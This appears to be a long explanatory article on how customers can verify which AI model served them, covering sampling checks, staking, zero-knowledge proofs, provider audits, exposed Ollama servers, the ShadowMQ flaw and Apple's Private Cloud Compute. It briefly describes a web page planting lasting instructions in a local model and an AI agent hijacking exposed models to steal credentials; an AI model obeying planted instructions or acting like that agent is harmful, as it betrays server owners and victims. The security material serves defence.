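| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.769 |

The AUC for detecting 4-bit compression exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens, about the length of a short summary. A network that penalises cheats also needs to keep false accusations rare. On a stricter version of the score, which allows at most 1% false alarms, detection reached 0.977 at 300 tokens and was nearly perfect at about 1,000. Subtler changes take more tokens to detect because a slightly altered model still picks the same token as the original more than 95% of the time.

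Without a shared seed, a checker can only measure how probable the text is overall, which a node can manipulate. Karvonen and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits and lowered its temperature until its text was as probable, on average, as the original model's. Checking overall probability then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still worked. Token-DiFR should also catch a node that writes with a small model and then gets the activations from the large one, because the small model would often choose different tokens.

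The method needs the model's weights, the seed and the node's exact procedure for choosing tokens. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested it with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. People also have to agree on what counts as honest, because when a different serving program ran Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly, its results differed from the reference about as much as results produced with a compressed attention cache.

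### VeriLLM pays other nodes to check

A paid checker can cheat too. Most answers come from the right model, so a checker that approved everything without running the model would usually be right. VeriLLM, a system by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), is designed to make this unprofitable. Every node puts down a deposit, which it loses if it breaks the rules. For each request, a public random draw picks one node to run each part of the model and several others to check that part.

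The checkers rerun their part and publish a fingerprint of their results. Only then does a second random draw decide which numbers they must reveal, so a checker who skipped the work has nothing suitable to show. If a share *α* of a node's numbers is wrong, the chance that *n* random samples all look right is at most

(1 − *α*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the numbers are wrong, a sample of 69 misses the problem less than 0.1% of the time. The checkers also keep their verdicts secret until everyone has submitted one, so they can't copy each other.

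Dishonest checkers could still reject a good answer. If 30% of all checkers are dishonest, they form a majority in about 22% of randomly chosen groups of three, but in only 5% of groups of 15. VeriLLM therefore lets a rejected node appeal to a larger group. If the node wins, the members of the first group who voted against it lose their deposits. If it loses, it pays for the second check. Dishonest checkers could also approve a bad answer, which is harder to correct because the node has no reason to appeal. An honest checker would have to submit a mathematical proof of the error.

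Wang and colleagues say that checking an answer takes about 1% as much work as producing it, but their timings suggest somewhat more. In a request that took 1.37 seconds, rechecking took 33 milliseconds, or 2.4%, with several nodes doing this work in parallel. They tested the comparison of activations on one model with 7 billion weights. The comparison clearly distinguished the full model from a compressed version, even when one run used an Apple processor and the other an Nvidia card.

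Checking also exposes the prompt to more people. With ten stages and three checkers per stage, 40 computers handle the request instead of ten. If one owner in 100 would snoop on the data, the chance that at least one such owner receives it rises from about 10% to 33%.

In PolyLink (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), checkers use other AI models to rate the quality of a node's answers instead of rerunning the model, and the median rating determines the node's pay. This could catch a node that returns nonsense, but not one that runs a cheaper model that writes good answers. The payment rule also creates a conflict of interest, because whatever a node loses through a low rating goes to the checkers. Checkers lose part of their deposit if their ratings stray too far from the median, but that doesn't help if most of them rate too harshly.

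### How many answers to check

A network doesn't have to check every answer. Suppose it checks a share *c* of answers at random, a node cheats on a share *f* of them, and every check of a dishonest answer succeeds. The chance that the node gets through *n* answers without being caught is

(1 − *cf*)ⁿ

If the network checks 1% of answers and the node cheats on every answer, the node's chance of giving 500 answers without being caught is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the node cheats on only a tenth of its answers, that chance rises to 61%, and it takes 5,000 answers to bring it down to 0.7%.

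A deposit can make even occasional cheating unprofitable. If the network checks 1% of answers, cheating loses a node money on average when the penalty is more than 100 times what the node saves on each dishonest answer. If it saves a tenth of a cent each time, a penalty of just over 10 cents is enough in theory. The node must not know in advance which answers the network will check, so Lin and Zhang's marketplace draws its random number only after the worker has signed for the job.

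Real checks can also give wrong results. If each check has a 1% chance of accusing an honest node, an honest node that goes through five checks has about a 5% chance of at least one false accusation. Networks can reduce this risk by combining evidence from several answers before imposing a penalty. For example, if detecting a compressed attention cache takes 3,000 tokens, the network would need to check about ten answers of 300 tokens each. At a checking rate of 1%, the node would deliver about 1,000 answers before the network had enough evidence.

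Spot checks are much less effective against someone who wants to alter one particular answer. If a node's owner changes the summary of a single valuable contract, checking 1% of answers will miss the change 99% of the time, and the owner may gain far more than 100 times the cost of running the model. For important documents, the customer should have every answer checked or send the same request to several unrelated nodes.

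### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing private data used in it, such as the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. With each answer, it can then supply a proof that those weights produced the answer. The customer can check the proof themselves, without seeing the weights or showing the prompt to anyone else.

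The main obstacle is the time and money needed to produce the proof. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Solberg (2026) reports that a newer system, Sable, is 40 to 64 times as fast per weight and token. On one graphics card, Sable proved a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and it costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. The proof is 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

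Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits only open models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which hides the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the answer on its way to the user. They might also help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

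FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, and its proofs are about 18.8 MB. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computation. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default. An optional setting covers a whole reply but uses a looser test, and the system can't detect when a provider cuts a reply short. Sable checks every token and the rule for when to stop.

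Both systems avoid rounding differences by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so there is exactly one correct result. The provider then has to serve that version, because the proof doesn't cover the original model's computation. Sable's version picks the same most probable token as the original 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions, though its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a standard knowledge test.

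Song proposes proving randomly chosen pieces of the original computation instead. This leaves the serving software unchanged, but under the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song argues that common forms of cheating, such as switching to another model, affect much more than half. Song reports full tests of whole responses only for models with 4 billion weights or fewer, so it is too early to say how well the approach works on large models.

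Spot checks reduce the amount of computing spent on proofs. If a proof takes 50 times as much computing as the answer, proving one answer in 100 adds 50% to the total, and proving one in 1,000 adds 5%. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits a small random share of requests in this way and reports that doing so reduces the number of requests a provider can handle by less than 1%.

### Auditing companies that sell open models

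Central operators can cut the same corners as anonymous nodes. Many companies sell access to the same open-weights models, so an outsider with the right hardware can check whether they ran the right one. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the random noise, so they didn't need the companies to share a seed.

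Groq's answers were close to those of the original 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their difference. The audit showed that the companies were running different configurations, but not that any of them had cheated. A dishonest company could pass the audit by running the full model only for requests with the temperature set to zero.

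TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that works at ordinary temperatures and needs only the text of the answers. The auditor runs a local copy of the advertised model and calculates how likely that copy would be to produce each answer. Honest companies may use different temperatures or hidden instructions, which shift all their answers in a similar way, so the auditor first adjusts for that shift. If too many answers still look unusual, the company may be sending some requests to another model.

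The researchers tested the method on 26 services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B through the gateway OpenRouter. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and wrongly flagged each of these services at most 6.9% of the time. To measure detection, they replaced a tenth of the answers with ones from another model:

| Advertised model | Substitute | Detected, answers up to 30 tokens | Detected, answers up to 400 tokens |
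|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The audit works well when the substitute is a clearly different model, but it can completely miss an older version of the same model. The results also don't measure how often companies cheat. The researchers created the substitutions themselves and classed the 26 services as honest based on published information and a short test of whether they followed the requested settings. They excluded ten other services that compressed the weights to about 4 bits, added their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature.

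An auditor can estimate in advance how many requests a test will need. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the formula

*m* = ln(1 ÷ *δ*) ÷ (*εq*)

where *ε* is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* the chance that one substituted answer gives itself away, and *δ* the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. If a company diverts 10% of requests, half of the substituted answers are recognisable and the auditor accepts a 1% chance of failure, about 92 requests are enough. If the company diverts only 1%, the auditor needs about 920.

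### Closed models

An outsider can't rerun Claude or ChatGPT, because the companies don't publish the weights. Customers also don't see the hidden instructions, the full reasoning or the random seed, so neither TOPLOC nor Token-DiFR works for them. The operator can use Token-DiFR to check its own servers, and might catch accidental faults like those that affected Claude in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to detect a simulated bug that disturbed the choice of just 1% of tokens.

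Researchers are trying to tell which model a closed service ran from the information the service reveals. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), for example, examines the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show users. Special hardware can also attest to which software a server is running, if the customer trusts the chip's manufacturer.

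Zero-knowledge proofs could give customers of a closed model stronger evidence without requiring the provider to reveal the weights. But a proof only links an answer to the weights behind the published commitment. It could show that the provider used the same model today as last month. Customers would still have to rely on the provider's claims about how the model was trained and what it can do.

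## Self-hosted models left open to the internet

A firm that runs an open model on its own server knows which model it is using, but it has to prevent unauthorized access, and many owners don't. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a scan that found 175,108 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular free program for self-hosting models.

### How many servers are open

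SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million sightings of Ollama servers in 130 countries during a 293-day search of the internet. China had about 30% of the servers and the United States just over 20%, according to TechInformed.

Only some of the servers were open at any one time. More than a third appeared only once, while 13% appeared more than 100 times and accounted for almost 76% of the sightings. These persistent servers averaged about 240 sightings each, which suggests that the scanners recorded a reachable server roughly once a day. If so, about 25,000 servers were open on a typical day. Some of the others may be home computers counted more than once, because internet providers often change their customers' addresses.

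Other counts vary widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found 12,269 open servers in February 2026, and insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, counted about 25,000 in April. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November. In May, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) put the number at about 300,000 but gave no method. These counts used different methods, so they can't show whether the problem is shrinking.

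### How a private program becomes public

According to its documentation, Ollama accepts requests at 127.0.0.1 by default. Every computer uses this address for itself, so only programs on the same machine can connect. If a law firm wants its staff to use the model from their own computers, someone has to change the OLLAMA_HOST setting. People often set it to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept connections on all the machine's network addresses.

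On a rented cloud server with a public address, that one change can open the model to the whole internet unless a firewall blocks it. A home or office router normally blocks incoming connections, so the owner also has to set up port forwarding, which tells the router to pass outside connections to a particular machine. *Remote Ollama access via Tailscale or WireGuard, no public ports* warns against this easy method and recommends a private network that only the owner's devices can join.

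Owners can also open a server without realising it. Many people install Ollama with Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, notes that Ollama's example command for Docker makes the program reachable from other machines. Docker also bypasses ufw, a common Linux firewall, so owners may wrongly believe they have blocked access to Ollama. The Docker setup probably explains why Cyera and *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) describe Ollama as open by default, contrary to its documentation.

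Other software can also expose a self-hosted model. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a Windows set-up of an Nvidia program that left Ollama's interface without a login. A malicious web page could have used that interface to plant lasting instructions in the model.

Ollama has no login, so anyone who can connect to it can use it. Users have requested a login since October 2023, and in September 2024 Ollama's founder turned down working code for one. The maintainers argue that organisations need different login systems, and that owners should put Ollama behind a proxy, a separate program that checks who is connecting. LeakIX calls this negligence, because most people who want to try a model will never set up a proxy. It compares Ollama to the database program MongoDB, which also used to require no login by default.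 In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB's developers eventually changed the default.

LeakIX counted only servers without a login, so its figures don't measure how many owners use a proxy. Still, requiring a password would have protected most of the 12,269 owners with little inconvenience to everyone else.

### What strangers do with an open server

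A stranger can list the models on an open server, run them at the owner's expense, delete them or add new ones. They can also copy a model that the owner has spent months customising.

SentinelOne is most concerned about tool use, in which a model can call software to run code, search files or contact another service. About 48% of the servers offered it. If such a model had access to a firm's documents, a stranger could ask it to summarize the firm's plans or list any passwords in the files. But the 48% is based on the abilities each server lists. The program that sends a request usually supplies the tools, so the figure doesn't show how many servers were connected to anything sensitive.

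There is better evidence that strangers look for these servers and use them. Decoy AI servers recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, most of them apparently reconnaissance, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). The security company Sysdig describes an attacker who found an open Ollama server and used its model to run an attack tool. The attacker needed no software flaw and paid nothing for the computing. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

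In its November scan, Rapid7 examined the list of models on each open server. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 lists, or 54.8%, contained signs of outside access. Some servers had more than one:

| Entry in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names that suggest someone was testing access | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare numerical address | 1,817 |
| Models loaded through free tunnels or from throwaway storage | 1,721 |
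| Models named after GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, probably small models renamed | 1,190 |
| Names containing coded file paths | 55 |

The file paths pointed to password files and cloud settings, but Rapid7 had no proof that the attackers obtained them. Owners could have added some of the other entries themselves, so the 54.8% may be too high as a measure of intrusions. It could also be too low, because a stranger can delete an entry or use a model without adding one. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the owners had apparently not checked their lists for five months.

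### ShadowMQ, one flaw in several programs

Owners who choose their own software can still have the same flaw. In November 2025 Oligo Security described ShadowMQ, its name for a flaw it had found in vLLM and in programs from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others.

These programs divide their work among several processes, which send each other messages through a library called ZeroMQ. The affected programs used pickle, a standard Python tool, to turn each message from bytes back into usable data. A pickle message can contain instructions as well as data, and Python may run them while unpacking the message. This is safe when every message comes from a trusted process, but the affected programs accepted messages over a network without checking the sender. An attacker who could reach the right port might therefore be able to take over the server.

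The flaw spread because developers copied code between projects. The affected file in SGLang, another widely used serving program, begins with a note that its authors adapted it from vLLM. Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. Each team then had to repair its own copy:

| Program | Repair, as of November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024: JSON, a format for data only, replaced pickle |
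| vLLM | May 2025: a safer engine became the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025: the program checks that each message carries a valid code made with a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025: msgpack, another data format, replaced pickle |
| SGLang | Incomplete |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research program | None |

Meta's fix came seven months before the fixes for vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. Even an owner who followed the news might have misjudged the urgency, because Meta's flaw had two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025).

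Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some of them clearly on working AI servers. Other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ, so this doesn't establish how many AI servers were vulnerable. Oligo advises owners to install the updates, restrict these ports to an internal network and require authentication for every message. Developers should not use pickle on untrusted data.

Central operators use the same programs. SGLang's published list of users includes xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. But a large operator can usually keep its internal ports behind several layers of protection, and it has staff to look for mistakes.

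The open Ollama servers share more than the serving program. SentinelOne found that 48% used the same compressed format for weights and the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 model families led every ranking. It warns that a flaw in how such models process certain text could affect many owners at once. That is only a possibility so far, but flaws in shared serving software have already occurred several times.

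A recent flaw was in llama.cpp, an engine that many self-hosters use. An optional component that spreads a model across several machines let outsiders crash an exposed server or run their own code on it. The flaw affected builds 11450 to 12657, and the developers released a repaired build on 24 November 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*. Older builds did not have the flaw. When owners run different versions, a new flaw may not affect every server, but owners who don't update remain exposed to flaws that later versions have fixed.

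### How quickly owners install a repair

OpenAI could distribute a security fix to every cluster within half an hour, using the same system that spread its faulty change in December 2024. When thousands of people run their own servers, each has to hear about a fix and install it.

In February 2026 a researcher at Cyera reported a flaw in Ollama that could reveal other users' prompts and any passwords or access keys in the program's memory. Ollama had a fix by 25 February. The next day, the researcher warned that releasing the fix without labelling it a security update would leave owners exposed. According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, the organisation that registers such flaws did not respond to two requests, and the public entry appeared only on 1 May. For the 65 days after the fix was ready, most owners had no particular reason to install it quickly. A central operator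 could have repaired its servers before anyone outside knew about the flaw.

Some owners don't update even after a public warning. LeakIX found that about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers it found, or 8%, still had a serious flaw that became public in 2024. Many of the others may have started with a newer version rather than being updated.

Censys has measured upgrade rates for two older business programs that companies run on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that 5% to 9% of exposed servers running Jenkins, a tool for software developers, moved to a newer version each month. For Cleo, a file-transfer program, the typical rate was 1.9%. If a share *u* of the remaining owners upgrades each month, the share still on the old version after *t* months is

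(1 − *u*)ᵗ

| Monthly upgrade rate | On the old version after 6 months | After a year | Time until half have upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (Cleo) | 89% | 79% | 36 months |
| 5% (Jenkins, low end) | 74% | 54% | 14 months |
| 9% (Jenkins, high end) | 57% | 32% | 7 months |

Jenkins owners hardly updated any faster when new flaws became public. Cleo owners updated faster only after a ransomware gang claimed to have attacked servers like theirs. By January 2025, 63% of the Cleo servers that Censys could find again had a newer version. The formula overestimates updating among the last few owners, because some servers are abandoned. For four products, including Jenkins and Cleo, the share of servers running the oldest versions barely changed between January 2024 and May 2026.

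Self-hosted AI software may not follow the same pattern, but many of its owners are also behind on updates. The most common AI-related product in Censys's scan was n8n, which connects AI models to other services and stores the passwords for those services. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys could read the version on 89% of the 113,926 exposed n8n servers, and that 76% of those had a version with at least one critical flaw. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI*, cautions that this doesn't prove attackers could exploit every one of them.

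Owners are often hard to warn. SentinelOne could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the Ollama servers it found. A cloud company can contact a customer or switch off a rented machine, but nobody has the same power over a home computer. insecurestack places much of the responsibility on cloud companies, which advertise one-click set-ups for self-hosted AI without properly explaining the risks.

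### What self-hosting offers

Most of these attacks fail if only the firm's own staff can reach the server. The lawyer's contract then stays in the office, and the firm can keep using the model even if a provider has an outage or changes its policy. A break-in exposes only one firm's documents, but if many firms' servers share a flaw, an attacker can write one program and run it against all of them.

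The open servers are probably a small minority of Ollama installations, so their number doesn't show that self-hosting usually goes wrong. Cyera reports 100 million downloads of Ollama from one website alone, but the number of users is unknown because one person may download it many times.

Self-hosted software can also use models that run on another company's servers. According to an older copy of Ollama's documentation, conversations do not leave the computer, but Ollama now also offers cloud models, which run on its own servers. Rapid7 found that 79% of open servers listed at least one of them. A lawyer who picks a cloud model by mistake when working on a contract sends the contract to an outside company. If the server's owner has signed in to an Ollama account, a stranger might also be able to use cloud models through that account. A firm that needs only local models can turn the cloud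 features off.

### What equal uptime would cost

SentinelOne picked out 5,000 of the open Ollama servers as especially capable and reliable. On average, they were online 87% of the time and offline about 47 days a year. If failures were independent, two such servers would provide 98.3% availability and three 99.8%, so a firm would need three to do better than a commercial provider with 99.5% availability. This comparison is probably unfair to self-hosting, because some owners switch their machines off at night. But even a well-run firm needs a spare server if it can't wait for repairs, and it should update its servers one at a time so that a faulty version doesn't disable them all.

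The time it takes to notice and repair a fault matters as much as the hardware. If the server fails at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks at it until nine on Monday morning, it is down for 63 hours, which is more than the provider's total of 44 hours for the year. A firm that closes at weekends may not mind, but one that needs the model day and night must have someone on call. Covering all 168 hours of a week with staff who work 40 hours each takes at least five people, which few small firms could justify for one model.

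Basic security checks take much less work. Cornelißen recommends testing the server from another network, such as a phone's mobile connection, and comparing its model list with the models staff installed. Remote users should connect through a private network or a proxy that requires a login. Limiting the server's outgoing connections stops a stranger from loading models onto it from unknown addresses. If an unexplained model appears, the firm should disconnect the server, save the evidence, replace any passwords and keys stored there, and rebuild the machine.

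The law firm also needs a record of who has used the model. LeakIX notes that Ollama does not log requests by default, so the proxy has to log them. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that must report a breach generally has 72 hours to do so after learning of it. Without logs, the firm may be unable to work out in that time which clients' contracts a stranger has seen.

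## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the attempt to blind the operator

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to run AI models that are too large for an iPhone or a Mac. It is a central service, but Apple designed it so that its own staff cannot read the prompts. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system in which only a locked-down server can decrypt the prompt, and outsiders can inspect that server's software. End-to-end encryption, which hides messages from the company that delivers them, would not work because a model needs the decrypted text to summarise it.

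### The path of one request

Suppose the lawyer opens a client's contract in the Notes app on an iPhone and asks for a summary. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, analysed the software on Apple's devices to find out what happens next. Together with Apple's own description, their work gives this sequence:

1. Software on the phone decides whether the phone's own model can do the job. In the tests, proofreading stayed on the device and summaries went to PCC. Users were not told, and had no setting to keep everything local.
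2. The phone takes a one-time token from its store to prove that it may use the service. It got these tokens in exchange for a longer-lived token, which Apple issued after checking that the device was genuine.
3. A load balancer offers the phone a small group of servers. The phone checks a signed statement of each server's software against a public log, and rejects any server that does not match.
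4. The phone encrypts the contract so that only the approved servers in that group can decrypt it.
5. The request travels through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's network address but cannot read the request, and Apple receives the request without the address.
6. A gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request to a server, which decrypts the contract, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

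Apple issues the tokens with blind signatures. The phone scrambles a token before Apple signs it and unscrambles it afterwards, and the signature remains valid. Apple can later recognise its own signature but cannot tell which device received the token.

The relay protects the lawyer's identity only as long as the relay operator and Apple do not compare records. The relay operator can also see the size and timing of the encrypted messages, as any eavesdropper on the route can.

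### Five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the system:

- Stateless computation: a server uses personal data only to answer the request, and keeps none of it afterwards, even for debugging.
- Enforceable guarantees: the hardware and software must enforce the privacy rules, so that users don't have to rely on staff obeying a policy.
- No privileged runtime access: staff have no special login that would let them get around the protections, even during an outage.
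- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one chosen person's data without breaking into much of the system.
- Verifiable transparency: outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the servers really run it.

Apple left remote login and general-purpose logging out of the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers. Only a fixed set of measurements can leave a server. Each restart creates a new encryption key for the server's data storage, which makes any data left from before the restart unreadable.

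Apple's ban on privileged access rules out the kind of emergency access that OpenAI promised to build after its December 2024 outage. Apple argues that such access is dangerous because an administrator who copies data from a failing server may copy users' prompts, and because criminals try to steal administrators' passwords. The ban also leaves Apple's engineers with fewer ways to investigate a fault. A bug like those that affected Claude in 2025 would be harder to trace if nobody could look at the bad answers.

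Non-targetability depends on the small group of servers in step 3. If an attacker controls one server in 1,000 and the phone encrypts each request for 20 servers chosen at random, the attacker could decrypt about 2% of requests, by the same formula as for curious owners in a swarm. The load balancer cannot identify who sent a request, so it cannot steer the lawyer's requests towards the compromised server, and the attacker gets only a random selection.

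### What outsiders can check

Apple records a fingerprint of every PCC software release in a public log, and it cannot remove an entry without detection. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the related software update comes out first. A researcher can compute the fingerprint of the published software, compare it with the log, and run a nearly identical version on a Mac. According to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*, Apple offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws.

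To record prompts secretly, Apple would have to list the recording software in the public log or change its phones to accept servers running unlisted software. Either would carry a high risk of discovery. But the log does not prevent misconduct, and a bad release could run for up to 90 days before researchers could examine it.

The software is also difficult to inspect. Apple publishes the source code of only some components. Dittmar and colleagues point out that researchers cannot compile that code and check that the result matches Apple's program, so they have to work from machine code.

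Tests by Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but some details differed from the documentation. One-time tokens worked between two and five times. The servers did not check that a one-time token came from the longer-lived token sent with it, although Apple's documentation said they did. The servers also skipped the signature check on the longer-lived token, even though the published source code contains one. The likely reason, according to *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is that a failed check stops the request only when a certain setting is on, and that setting is off by default. Apple thanked Dittmar and colleagues and clarified its documentation, but left the checks unchanged.

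None of these faults exposed anyone's prompt, but they show that reading the code is not enough, because a setting can switch off a check that the code contains.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is expected if the servers delete everything, but it is weak evidence of deletion, because a server that stored prompts and never used them would give the same answers.

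Anonymity makes the service harder to protect from abuse. Zhou and colleagues showed that an attacker could steal tokens from one Mac and use the victim's allowance on another, because the servers could not identify who was presenting a token. Apple addressed this in macOS 26.2.

### Trusted execution environments on ordinary servers

PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Other operators can use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the owner's administrators never receive. Intel sells two versions. SGX protects a single program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on part of a real one). AMD's SEV-SNP is similar to TDX, and Nvidia extends the protection to its graphics chips.

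Remote attestation, the signed statement in step 3, shows the user that the protection is switched on. The processor contains a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for. When the protected software starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with that key. The user's computer sends the data only after checking that the signature leads back to the manufacturer and that the fingerprint matches the expected software.

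Unlike checking an answer by recomputing it, attestation happens before the prompt leaves the user's computer and works for models whose weights are secret. But it only identifies the software, so an approved program that saves every prompt would still pass.

Encrypting data on its way between chips takes time. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured the slowdown by running Llama 2 with and without protection. They tested SGX and TDX on Intel server processors, and Nvidia's version on one H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud. They reported a throughput loss of 4% to 7% for the model with 7 billion weights. An operator would need about 7.5% more machines to make up for a 7% loss. Intel provided funding and hardware for the study.

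Individual results varied more widely, and later studies disagree in both directions:

| Study | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, SGX | Llama 2 | 4.8% to 6.2% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, TDX | Llama 2 | 5.5% to 10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Nvidia H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4.4% to 7.5% |
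| Mozilla, 2026 | One Nvidia H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Mozilla, 2026 | One Nvidia H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Confidential.ai, 2026 | Four Nvidia B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| Confidential.ai, 2026 | Eight Nvidia B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | about 3% |

The Mozilla figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but it divides by the slower speed. As a share of the normal speed, the losses are 15% and 17%. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

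Asad and Grunseid offer an explanation for such large differences in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but their measurements are detailed. A processor has to send the graphics chip an instruction for each piece of work, and protection raised the time per instruction from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a simplified model that needed about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the software sent all the instructions as one package, the slowdown was only 4%. With standard settings, real serving programs lost 30% to 40% of their performance.

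Splitting a model across chips can also increase overhead. When Chrapek and colleagues used two Intel processors instead of one, TDX's overhead rose to between 12% and 24%. Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other graphics chips, but the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts both.

Even the worst of these losses is small compared with the overhead of computing on encrypted data, which Chrapek and colleagues put at up to 10,000 times the normal work. Cunningham's estimate that shielded hardware is two to three times slower seems too high for a well-configured system.

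### TEE.fail and the chip makers' replies

None of these speed tests examined whether the protection holds. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix announced *TEE.fail*, an attack that defeats the protection on several vendors' hardware. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server.

The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs with equipment costing less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). In some cases these included attestation-signing keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. The researchers also used extracted keys to undermine Nvidia's protection, and ran AI work without a TEE. A user's computer could then receive a valid attestation and send a contract to a machine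 whose owner can read it.

AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because SEV-SNP is not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel does not plan one either, according to SC Media.

These replies are easier to accept for a guarded data centre, where few people can touch the servers and the operator knows who they are. But they leave a gap in the promise to protect data from the operator, because the operator controls access to the building.

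### Apple's system in Google's data centres

Apple planned for physical attacks from the start. It photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server arrives. It also assumes that some attacks will succeed, so it tries to prevent attackers from choosing their victims.

These precautions became more important in June 2026, when Apple began to run part of PCC in buildings it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Google Cloud will handle the most demanding tasks, with models that Apple built using the technology behind Google's Gemini. The servers use TDX-equipped Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple is also keeping its own servers running.

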